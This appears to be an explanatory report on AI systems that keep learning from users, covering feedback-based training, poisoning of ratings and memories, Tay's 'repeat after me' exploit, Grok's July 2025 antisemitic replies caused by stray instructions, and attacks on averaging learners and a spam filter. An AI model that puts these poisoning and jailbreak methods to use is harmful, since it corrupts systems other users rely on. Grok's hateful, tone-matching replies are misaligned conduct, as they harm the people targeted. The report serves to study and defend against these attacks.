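# Public AI systems that keep learning from their users: manipulation, drift and repair

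## How public AI systems learn from their users

Continual learning is training, or other lasting adaptation, that continues after a system's release. Recommendation feeds and spam filters have worked this way for years. Chatbots do too, but more slowly. Their operators collect what people type and how they react to the answers, then use some of it to change the system for later users. This keeps a product up to date and adapts it to what people want. It also gives the public some control over how the product behaves, which some people abuse. The best-known early case is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users turned racist within a day of its launch in 2016.

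A chatbot runs on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights during training, and an ordinary conversation does not change them. For example, telling a model in a chat that it did a good job leaves its weights unchanged, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explained in early 2026. Any effect of the praise would come later and less directly.

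### One turn of the update loop

Public AI systems learn from their users through an update loop, in which the operator serves the system to users, collects their input, chooses what to learn from, changes the system and serves it again. For example, a company might run a chatbot with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under every answer. At any moment, the company is serving a particular checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and everyone talks to a copy of it.

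A feedback signal is any user reaction that goes into training, such as a thumbs-up on a cover letter the AI helped write, a click, an accepted suggestion or a complaint. When a user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?* OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, though it leaves out business customers' data by default. People who have opted out can still choose to send OpenAI a rating.

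Few users rate anything. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a feedback loop at Meta, whose chatbot lets people put a heart on a message. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages got one. The team still preferred hearts to thumbs-up ratings, because hearts were more closely correlated with whether people came back. A ten-percentage-point increase in hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

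The company then decides which conversations to learn from. It can remove spam and personal details and change the mix. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples and raised the share that users had marked with a heart to 10%, a hundred times the natural rate. This gave the few people who press the heart button far more influence on training than their numbers would suggest. The team also noticed that users rarely reward a refusal, even a proper one. Trying to filter out the resulting bias helped little, so the team left the data mostly unfiltered, including hostile examples, and relied on a separate safety score at the next stage to compensate.

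Next comes preference tuning, which is training that makes approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Some methods work straight from the ratings. They track the quantity

r(x, y) = log [ π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. If the old model gave a certain answer 1% of the time and the new one gives it 2% of the time, r is log 2, or about 0.69. Training pushes r up for answers with a thumbs-up and down for answers with a thumbs-down.

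Other operators, including Meta's team, train the chatbot using a reward model, a separate model that predicts how people would rate an answer and so can score answers that nobody has rated. For each prompt, Meta's chatbot produced four candidate answers, a reward model scored them, and training moved the chatbot towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Meta used three reward models, each with its own set of prompts. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on hearts ranged from 0 to 0.3 across the experiments. One round used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for a day or two.

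Before release, the company tests the new checkpoint against the old one. The test needs a fixed reference of trusted data, meaning examples from a source that attackers cannot write to. User reactions do not qualify, even when they predict popularity well. Han and colleagues ran their heart-predicting model over the answers of ten chatbot versions to 10,000 fixed prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live use. But the model was trained on the public's reactions, so it would reproduce any slant the public had introduced, and the team advises using it only alongside separate checks on matters such as factuality and safety.

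Finally, Meta ran a live trial that randomly assigned users to different versions. If a new version does well in such a trial, it replaces the old one for everyone, and the process repeats using reactions to the slightly different chatbot.

### Where the learning ends up

An AI system can retain what it learns even if its weights don't change. For agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) defines continual learning as using past interactions and feedback to update the weights, the stored state outside them, or both. It also matters how often the operator updates the system and how much of the model changes.

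Developers of the big chatbots normally retrain them in occasional batches. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, repeated for each new version. GitHub takes a similar approach with the model that suggests edits in its Copilot coding assistant, and has shipped several major updates since launch.

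Few language models have their weights updated many times a day. The clearest case is the code editor Cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that one update cycle of its code-completion model takes 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports new versions of its coding agent as often as every five hours. The practice is more familiar outside language models, since social media feeds adjust to their users in real time.

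A method that needs less computation leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, usually by low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose part of the model is a square grid of weights W, 4,096 on a side. LoRA adds a correction BA to it, where B is a tall, thin grid and A a short, wide one. If the narrow side of each is 8, training has to set about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Companies already use LoRA to customise models in advance, but training the add-on while people are using the system is still at the research stage. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype in which one chip answers requests while another trains the add-on on recent exchanges, and the server loads each new version when it is ready. In a test where simulated attackers tried to make a small model break its instructions, the model's success rate rose from 27% to 75%, whereas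 placing past examples in the prompt left it at 24%. An automatic checker supplied the reward, so the test provides little evidence about learning from people. The choice between adapting the prompt and adapting the weights remains open, and *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026) sets up a common protocol for comparing them.

The remaining method doesn't change the model's weights. The system saves text, such as a fact about the user or a rule drawn from a correction, and adds the relevant piece to the prompt when a similar request comes along. Claude's memory of its users works this way. *Learning on the Job* (2026) applies this method to workplace agents by turning feedback into written rules. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), an agent looks up a stored skill, uses it and then revises it based on the result. The paper also states that most agents run on frozen models because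 constant retraining is too expensive and complex.

Stored text is the form of continual learning that people are most likely to encounter in 2026. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes memories and revised instructions as already arriving, because they are cheap and easy to inspect or reverse, and predicts that routine weight updates will take longer. *When Memories Get Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that better memory will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027. Neither source counts deployed systems, so both accounts are informed guesses.

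The damage from a bad lesson depends a good deal on where it sits.

| Where the lesson sits | Who gets it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, retrained in batches | Every user | At the next release, often months later |
| Weights, updated many times a day | Every user | Within hours |
| Small add-on, trained during use | One user, or everyone who shares the add-on | During the session |
| Stored text | One user, or everyone who shares the store | At the next request that calls it up |

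In the last two rows, the harm depends on whether what the system learns from one user is applied to others. A false note that a chatbot keeps about one person misleads only that person, but a false rule that a company's support agent learns from one customer and applies to all of them can do as much harm as a bad checkpoint, and sooner.

### What an attacker controls

Poisoning means deliberately giving a system input that it will learn from, in order to change its later behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards institute NIST, defines it more narrowly as interference with a model during training. The wider sense is more useful for public systems, where a planted memory can have the same effect as a planted training example.

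*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes how much an ordinary user can control the training data of a chatbot that learns from thumbs-up ratings. Each training example consists of a prompt, an answer and a rating. The attacker chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model always writes the answer. To teach the chatbot a falsehood, the attacker must therefore get the model to state it and then approve that answer. Earlier studies of poisoned ratings mostly assumed that the attacker could write the answer too. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who can insert training samples but cannot choose their labels. The chatbot user is in nearly the opposite position, controlling the label fully but the text only indirectly.

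The attacker also controls the number of accounts. Hillel and colleagues note that operators have tended to regard ratings as low-risk partly because one person's vote has little effect among many others. Fake accounts, which one person or group runs to look like independent users, weaken that protection. But an outsider normally cannot see the model's weights or tell which ratings the company trained on, and has to wait for the next release to find out whether the attack worked.

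Not every system limits the attacker's words in this way. Users can make a chatbot say anything if it repeats text on request, and a memory feature may save a user's sentence almost as typed.

Tricking a model within one conversation is a different kind of attack. Vassilev and colleagues call it a jailbreak when someone uses a prompt to get around the restrictions on a model's output, for instance to obtain instructions it would normally refuse to give. The answer may do harm, but the model's weights don't change, so the next user gets the same model. The jailbreak can affect later conversations only if the system keeps something from the exchange. The user might give the forbidden answer a thumbs-up and so send the exchange into the next round of training, or the system might save part of it as a memory.

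A system can also change for the worse without an attacker. Drift is gradual change in users' input or in the system's behaviour, whether or not anyone intends it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses security questions. Many of the users who object are security professionals with good reasons, so an assistant that learns from user satisfaction will refuse less and less.

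### Whether deployed systems should keep learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They write about reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and adjusts according to a numerical reward. They object to what they call "train-then-fix", where developers train a system, freeze it, watch it get worse and eventually retrain it.

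The argument for learning after release requires that the best possible behaviour be out of the system's practical reach and that a reward keep coming in. A checkers program that has solved the game fails the first condition and has no reason to keep learning. Where both conditions hold, any fixed behaviour can be improved and the reward helps to show where, so an operator who ignores it gives up performance without gaining anything in return.

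The world also changes after a system is released, and Behdin and colleagues trace this to four sources. A recommender alters the tastes it is predicting. Markets, seasons and hardware change independently of the system. Operators revise their goals, sometimes because the law has changed. Users bring situations that the training data didn't contain. The paper's best commercial example is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 let its driver-matching system keep learning from the results of its matches. Each match moves a driver and so changes the next set of choices. Lyft tested the system extensively by alternating between policies in live service before rolling it out everywhere. It brought in over $30 million a year in additional revenue.

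The case for freezing a model's weights rests on testing. When a safety institute examines a frozen model, it examines the same model the public will use, so its findings hold until the next version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that if the weights keep changing, the findings describe a model that no longer exists. New learning can also overwrite the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, because that training is stored in the same weights as everything else. Repair is harder too, because nobody knows how to reliably remove a bad lesson from the weights, whereas an operator can delete a bad document from a memory store. In January 2026 the initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models.

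Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed system is no safer, because it either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. This is the weakest part of their case when applied to a public chatbot, because the people who step in can also inspect a new checkpoint before anyone uses it. They also limit their claim to settings where the reward "exists and can be trusted", but they list click-through rates among the reliable kinds. Faking a completed Lyft ride takes a driver, a car and a fare, while faking a click or a thumbs-up requires none of these, so their argument is much stronger for Lyft than for a chatbot that anyone can rate.

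A frozen chatbot that its operator retrains every few months still learns from its users' ratings, including poisoned ones, but freezing gives the operator time to inspect the ratings first. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate way to learn, and they want continuous monitoring and a fallback policy for systems that update faster. They still disagree with the usual practice on one point: they would let the system decide when to update, while most chatbot companies leave that decision to their staff.

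## Chatbots that repeat what users say: Tay and Grok

A chatbot can repeat a user's words or tone without learning anything, if it has a rule or an instruction to reuse what it has just received. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes an early example, Eliza, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Eliza picked out a keyword in the user's message, chose a matching rule and returned the message in different words. This did little harm because only the user saw the result. A chatbot that posts publicly under a company's name is much more tempting to abuse.

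Microsoft's Tay in 2016 and xAI's Grok in 2025 are the two best-known failures of this kind. Most of Tay's famous offensive posts required no learning, although many people took them as proof that it had learned from its users. The distinction matters for repair because a company can quickly delete a rule or an instruction, but anything the system has learned and stored in its weights, or in a collection of users' text, remains after that deletion.

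### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 on Twitter and two messaging services, Kik and GroupMe. Tay wrote like a 19-year-old American woman, for an audience aged 18 to 24. Microsoft wanted to entertain people and to study how they converse. Kati London, a researcher on the project, said before the release that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, according to BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi*. Tay's website said the same and added that the experience would become more personal, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

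Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that the team had built filters, run studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested Tay under a range of conditions. Tay also had pre-written replies on some sensitive subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* (2019) gives the example of Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold.

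Russell Thomas, a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed what happened next in a post on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016). A discussion of Tay began at 11:00 on launch day on /pol/, a board of the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people. For almost six hours they tried to provoke Tay more or less at random, which got some laughs but, in Thomas's reading, did not corrupt it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered by chance that Tay obeyed the command "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan.

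Users got around Tay's defences with the repeat command. In one exchange that BuzzFeed News reproduced, a user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay declined to comment on such issues. The user then tried the repeat command, which worked. Tay also had a game in which it circled a face in a photograph and added a caption, and people abused it by sending a picture of Hitler.

Tay signed off shortly after midnight. By then it had posted more than 96,000 messages, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), or about 100 a minute over 16 hours. It isn't clear how many were offensive. Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk* reported that Microsoft deleted many of the worst and blocked users who had prompted them. A week later the company accidentally put Tay back online during a test, and it posted about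 drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Microsoft later released a successor, Zo.

### Whether Tay learned anything

Microsoft's explanation changed over two days. In its first statement, quoted by Fortune (2016), the company said of Tay, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." A spokesperson then told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In the 25 March post, Lee blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability and admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Lee did not say what the vulnerability was, as The Next Web (2016) pointed out at the time. Microsoft never published how the attack worked, so outsiders had to infer it from Tay's posts.

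The dictated posts are the easiest to explain, because the command appears just above them in the thread. In flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016), Davi Ottenheimer reports that he analysed tens of thousands of posts and found that dictation caused almost all of the objectionable ones. He says many people thought otherwise because attackers took screenshots of only Tay's last message, which made their own words look like Tay's opinion. The sample he published was small and, by his own description, not random, so his finding about dictation is one reader's estimate.

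Some other posts repeated what users had said. Ethics Unwrapped's *Tay's Trespasses* (2025) describes a user who told Tay that an antisemitic conspiracy theory about the September 11 attacks seemed likely, after which Tay soon stated it as fact. Fortune reported that Tay was designed to repeat users' statements to engage them. This kind of repetition requires no memory beyond the conversation.

Tay also wrote a few offensive posts that no user had dictated. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay's answer brought in Hitler. The Verge found that Tay responded to mentions of Caitlyn Jenner with both warm praise and a transphobic remark. Tay may not have learned to write such offensive remarks from Twitter users, because Microsoft had built it before launch from a large body of text, which the company described only as "public data". Thomas thought the Gervais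 answer looked like an ordinary mistake by a program that joins related words into sentences.

If one user had dictated a phrase to Tay and Tay had later used it unprompted with someone else, that would be better evidence of learning. Thomas at first wrote that this had happened, but he withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none. His search is evidence against learning but doesn't rule it out, because he had no access to Tay's code and Microsoft had already deleted many posts.

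Two catalogues of attacks on AI systems support the opposite view. One is ATLAS, a public catalogue run by MITRE, an American non-profit. According to its entry on Tay, which PromptRiskDB reproduces, attackers used the repeat command to skew Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated the abuse to innocent users. The other, the earlier Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, also classifies the case as poisoning on its *Case Studies Page*. That classification carries some weight because Microsoft helped to produce the catalogue, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020). Even so, a catalogue entry is much weaker evidence than a phrase that anyone could trace from one conversation to another.

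Part of the disagreement is about the word "learning". Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, wrote in MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) that Tay recorded users' text, cut it up and reassembled it, and that this hardly deserved to be called learning. If Tay did reuse one person's stored text in its replies to others, that would still count as continual learning in the broad sense, because the effect would outlast the conversation. However, Hammond gives no examples of this.

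Thomas quotes a developer whose own small chatbot did seem to learn racism from a user. It turned racist within a day or two of launch, and the logs pointed to one vitriolic user as the source. The developer left it running, and after a few months of other conversations the racism was much rarer, though it still appeared occasionally. This account is only a comment on a web forum, but its developer could use the logs to trace the behaviour to a particular person, which is missing in Tay's case. Users dictated Tay's best-known posts, and the popular story that it learned to be racist in a day remains possible but unproven.

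### The same technology in China

Microsoft had reason to expect a better result. It had released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014, according to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*. Lee wrote that about 40 million people were using it, while Neff and Nagy report 20 million registered users. Many turned to it for company when they were lonely or had lost a job.

XiaoIce worked partly by searching a store of recorded conversations for ones that resembled the current exchange, then ranking the possible answers. Its developers said in 2016 that these stored scenarios covered 51% of common human conversations and that XiaoIce had entered a "self-learning and self-growing loop". Neff and Nagy describe Tay as built on the same technology. If Tay added its Twitter conversations to a similar store, it could have repeated hostile ones to other users. This makes it more plausible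 that Tay learned from its users during its 16 hours, but that is still a guess.

Neff and Nagy see the contrast as showing how much the setting matters, since functionally similar code did well in one place and disastrously in another. They note that the Chinese networks were less public, and New America adds that speech there was more restricted. On Twitter, offensive replies could reach a large audience, and people on 4chan could organise to produce more.

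The comparison is weak, however, because the language, users, platforms and level of censorship all differed, and XiaoIce had been running for two years. It is also unclear whether XiaoIce had a repeat command. If it didn't, the main attack on Tay would have failed against XiaoIce regardless of the platform or how badly its users behaved.

### Who was responsible

In his statement, Lee accepted "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". He also attributed the failure to an attack by some users, and argued that a company cannot fully predict how people will misuse such a system without learning from mistakes, often in public.

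*Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, 2017) rejects that defence, arguing that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". The paper is about learning software, meaning any program that changes itself in response to its interactions. Developers cannot be confident about how such a program will behave, because its behaviour depends on input they haven't seen. They should therefore expect to be surprised, and should limit the possible damage before release.

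Their most practical suggestion is that Microsoft staff should have monitored Tay closely enough, at least on its first day, to keep offensive posts from reaching the public. The attackers would then have had no audience and could not have known whether they had succeeded. At 100 posts a minute and ten seconds to check each one, reviewing everything would have taken about 17 people at a time. Microsoft could have afforded that, or it could have made Tay post less often.

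Miller and colleagues also want developers to start with volunteers in a controlled setting, to submit such systems to something like a university's ethics review, and to be open about what they don't know. They question whether Microsoft took Tay down because of its posts or because of the outcry, since Lee's account doesn't make clear how closely anyone was watching Tay.

Their main argument assumes that Tay's bad behaviour came from learning. If Tay was mostly repeating what users dictated, the behaviour was predictable, because the same command would work every time and a tester could have found it by typing three words. Thomas draws this conclusion and blames poor quality control. In Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016), he suggests that the command was left over from ALICE, an older open-source chatbot whose rules included one for "repeat after me".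 The evidence for this is thin. When Thomas tried that phrase on an online version of ALICE, it answered with three dots, although "repeat this" did work, and Microsoft has not confirmed the connection. But wherever the command came from, failing to catch it is harder to excuse than an unforeseeable result of learning would be.

To examine responsibility for Tay's behaviour, Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 posts commenting on it, each from a different Twitter user. Some treated Tay as the victim of bad people, and others as a sign that technology was getting out of control. Neff and Nagy find neither view satisfying, because each places the cause on only one side. They propose the term "symbiotic agency" for the way a chatbot's program, its designers' intentions and its users' ideas of what it is for together produce its actions.

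This theory fits the dictated posts well. The user supplied every word, and Microsoft supplied the command and a widely watched account. But the theory describes how the posts came about without settling how much blame each side deserves. Neff and Nagy say they are not trying to explain why Tay became antisocial. The attackers are to blame for what they wrote, but only Microsoft could have removed the command, slowed the account down or kept it off a platform with a well-known harassment problem. Caroline Sinders, a critic whom Neff and Nagy quote, argued that if people can teach a bot to be racist, the bot has a design flaw. Her argument is persuasive for a public product, because some users will always be hostile and the operator has to plan for them.

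### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people on the social network X (formerly Twitter) when they tag it in a post. On 8 July 2025, it began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself by a nickname based on Hitler's, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

Three days later xAI published a far more detailed explanation than Microsoft's. Grok writes each reply from a prompt assembled by the system, which includes the company's standing instructions and the posts Grok is answering. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a change elsewhere in the code began adding a discarded set of instructions to that prompt.

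The company then experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible, partly by ablation (removing pieces of a system to see what changes), and blamed three lines. The first described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "Reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

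With these lines in place, Grok tended to match the posts already in a thread, including any hate speech. The instruction to be engaging could override the values that would normally have made it refuse. Its reply then became part of the thread, and the next request could build on it. Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* describes a thread in which Grok told a Holocaust joke at a user's request and later used a neo-Nazi number code that nobody had asked for.

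xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at 3:13 p.m. on 8 July, about 16 hours after the change. It had also begun removing offensive posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported.

According to xAI, the model's weights did not change during those 16 hours, and other services that used Grok were unaffected. Grok also did not carry anything from one hostile thread into others. The bad instructions applied to all users, but the material Grok copied in each thread came from the users in that thread. In this respect Grok's failure resembles Tay's repeat command, except that Grok copied users' tone and attitude in sentences it wrote itself.

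This account comes from xAI's investigation of itself and leaves some things unexplained. On the day of the posts, xAI talked of updating the model "where training could be improved", but it later said the model was not at fault. Musk, quoted by CBS News, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which fits the three lines better.

xAI had also changed Grok's published instructions on purpose a few days earlier. The new text told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, and to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Musk had complained that Grok was parroting the established media. Neither of these lines is among the three that xAI blamed, but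 they push in a similar direction, and nobody outside the company can separate their effect from that of the accidental change. Czopek adds that Grok's training probably played a part. This is plausible, because an instruction to match the tone of a thread can only bring out what the model is already willing to write.

It was also the second such failure in two months. In May 2025, Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reported that xAI traced this to an unauthorised change in the bot's prompt. The company says that it tests both the model and the complete Grok system before releasing changes, but altered instructions reached the public both times.

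### Repair when the weights have not changed

xAI did not have to retrain anything. It deleted the added instructions, reorganised the code around them and simulated the threads that had set off the worst replies, to confirm that the problem had gone. It also added monitoring and new checks before release.

This was not obvious during the episode. Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* reports that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suspected xAI had quietly launched a new model. She said a proper repair would probably mean retraining, with filters and prompt changes as stopgaps. An operator can often find out which repair it needs by asking the same questions in a fresh conversation, without the suspect instructions or any hostile posts. If the bad answers stop, the cause was in the prompt. Otherwise,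 the operator has to look at the weights or at whatever text the system has stored.

Users cannot repair a chatbot by arguing with it. CBS News found that Grok several times acknowledged an error about a person who seems not to have existed, but kept making antisemitic comments about the same name, sometimes later in the same conversation. The admissions did not change Grok's instructions or the earlier posts in the thread.

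Public traces of the episode also remained after xAI deleted the instructions. A newer version, Grok 4, had no surname, so when people asked for one it searched the web and found a viral meme about the Hitler nickname (Willison, 2025). xAI responded with another instruction, telling Grok not to trust outside sources on the web and X about its identity (Willison, 2025). Any traces that survived the clean-up could also end up in the weights of a later model, because Grok is partly trained on posts from X, according to Czopek.

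## How far a minority of users can shift what a system learns

A hostile user trying to change what a system learns has to compete with everyone else it learns from. If the system learns a simple average, a few lines of algebra show how far a minority can shift it. Large language models are harder to analyse, and a very small number of poisoned examples can sometimes change what they learn.

### A running average under attack

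Suppose a shopping assistant learns the usual price of a second-hand bicycle from prices that users report. Honest reports average $200. To keep out absurd values, the assistant ignores any report more than a distance r from its current estimate, and r is $50. After accepting a report x, it moves its estimate c a small part of the way towards x:

c_new = c + (x − c) / n

If n is 1,000, each report closes one thousandth of the gap. Measuring c as the distance from the honest average is simplest, because c then starts at 0.

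Attackers who want to push the price up should report c + r, the highest value the filter accepts. Each such report raises the estimate by r/n. An honest report is 0 on average, so it moves the estimate by −c/n. If a share v of the reports is hostile, the average change per report is

[v r − (1 − v) c] / n

At first c is 0 and nothing opposes the attackers. As c grows, honest reports pull back harder, while the hostile push stays the same because the filter moves along with the estimate. The estimate stops moving, on average, when the two balance:

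c = v r / (1 − v)

With 10% hostile reports, the shift is 0.11r, or about $5.60 on a $200 bicycle. The step size affects only how fast the estimate moves, so it doesn't appear in the formula. With n = 1,000, the estimate covers half of that shift in about 770 reports, 77 of them hostile.

When 50% of reports are hostile, the shift reaches r and the filter starts to reject honest reports. Nothing then pulls the estimate back, so attackers can move it as far as they like. This threshold assumes that honest reports all lie close to their average. If they are spread out, the filter starts rejecting some of them at a much lower share of hostile reports. For example, it rejects an honest seller's report of $160 once the estimate passes $210, which takes only about 17% hostile reports.

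The operator can instead center the filter on trusted data, for example by accepting only reports within $50 of the average in verified sales. The highest hostile report the filter accepts is then always r, and the estimate settles at the plain average of the two groups' reports, v × r + (1 − v) × 0 = vr.

| Hostile share of reports | Shift if the filter follows the estimate | Shift if the filter is anchored |
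|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01r | 0.01r |
| 10% | 0.11r | 0.10r |
| 20% | 0.25r | 0.20r |
| 40% | 0.67r | 0.40r |
| 50% | r, then no limit | 0.50r |

Anchoring matters when attackers supply most of the input, even briefly, as they might overnight or on a subject few people ask about. It makes little difference against a small minority. The drawback is that if bicycle prices really rise by more than $50, an anchored filter will reject correct reports until somebody updates the trusted data.

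The share v is a fraction of reports, not of users. If 1% of users are hostile and each sends ten times as many reports as an honest user, v is about 9%. The way the operator selects data can also raise v. For example, Meta preferred messages that users had marked with a heart, which would raise v if attackers had given some of the hearts.

### The cost of adapting fast

A learner with a fixed step gradually forgets old reports. It could instead average its whole history, giving every report equal weight. If it starts with n reports, the next one has a weight of 1/(n + 1), the one after that 1/(n + 2), and so on. In the worst case, where all new input is hostile, i more reports move the estimate by

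r [1/(n+1) + 1/(n+2) + … + 1/(n+i)] ≈ r ln(1 + i/n)

The fixed-step learner moves by r × i/n. With n = 1,000, the two compare as follows.

| Shift the attackers want | Hostile reports needed, whole history | Hostile reports needed, fixed step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1r | about 105 | 100 |
| r | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 3r | about 19,000 | 3,000 |

A long memory therefore protects well against a large shift but hardly at all against a small one. It also slows recovery. If attackers push both learners off by 0.5r and then stop, the fixed-step learner halves its error after about 690 honest reports. The long-memory learner needs about 1,650, because the hostile reports stay in its average permanently.

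A long memory slows the drift caused by a steady minority but does not prevent it. If 10% of reports are hostile, the whole-history learner also drifts towards 0.11r, covering 90% of that distance in about 11,900 reports, compared with 2,600 for the fixed-step learner. This gives the operator more time to notice, but the system is just as slow to follow a real change in prices.

### The theorems behind the formulas

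These results are a one-dimensional version of theorems that Kloft and Laskov proved about a kind of intrusion detector in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2012). The detector represents each request to a website as a point in a many-dimensional space. It keeps a running average of normal requests and raises an alarm about any request further than r from that average. An attacker who wants to get a particular harmful request accepted from outside that boundary first sends a series of requests just inside it, which move the average towards the harmful one.

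Kloft and Laskov proved the logarithmic formula for a detector that keeps all past data points, which other researchers had studied in 2006, and the linear formula for a detector with a fixed step. They also simulated attacks on a detector that discards the stored point most similar to each new one. The attack still progressed linearly, although this rule looks safer because it keeps the remaining points varied. With many dimensions, the attack progressed faster than against the plain fixed-step detector.

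For an attacker with a limited share of the traffic, they proved the limit v/(1 − v), measured in multiples of r. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker knows the algorithm, the training data and the current average, and can add requests but not alter existing ones.
- The detector starts from clean data, and r never changes.
- Honest requests come independently from one unchanging distribution, centred on the starting average, and none lies further than r from it.
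- Each new request has the same probability v of being hostile.
- The detector accepts every honest request, even after the average has moved.

The first assumption favours the attacker, which is sensible in a security proof. The third is harder to accept, because if honest traffic never changed, the detector would not need to keep learning. In a live system, the operator also has to tell an attack from a real change in behaviour, which the theorem does not cover.

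Kloft and Laskov drop the last assumption in a further theorem. Here the operator watches the rate of false alarms, meaning honest requests that the detector rejects, and restores a safe version if the rate exceeds a limit α. The average shift is then at most

[v + α(1 − v)] / [(1 − v)(1 − α)]

again in multiples of r. With 10% hostile traffic and a false-alarm limit of 0.5%, this is 0.117 instead of 0.111. Watching for false alarms thus prevents the runaway shift at almost no cost in accuracy, provided that honest requests are spread evenly on both sides of the average in the direction of the attack.

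In the 2010 version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov tested the theory using real web traffic from a German research institute and 20 known attacks on web servers. According to the formula, an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. In a simulation, an attack with a predicted threshold of 15.2% failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. They argue that such a share would be very expensive to buy on a busy site. It would be cheap on a quiet site, as would the same share of a chatbot's ratings on an obscure subject.

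### A spam filter in 2008

Most deployed systems learn more than one average. A spam filter, for example, learns a separate score for each word, and many words are rare. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues used this to attack SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They wanted to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that its owner would switch it off.

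SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail:

score = (share of spam containing the word) / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

Attackers send a spam filter messages stuffed with ordinary words. The attack works without any mislabeling, because when the filter's owner correctly labels these messages as spam, the filter learns that ordinary words are a sign of spam.

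The attack needs few messages because it works mostly through rare words, where hostile messages can outnumber the honest ones. In a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, a word that appears in 50 legitimate messages and 10 spam ones scores 0.17, which marks it as a sign of legitimate mail. After 101 attack messages containing the word, its score rises to 0.69. A common word that appears in half of the legitimate mail and 40% of the spam barely changes, from 0.44 to 0.45. These figures leave out the slight smoothing that SpamBayes applies to its scores.

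Nelson and colleagues tested a spam filter on real emails, mostly from the energy company Enron, and filled their attack messages with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups. When 101 attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter.

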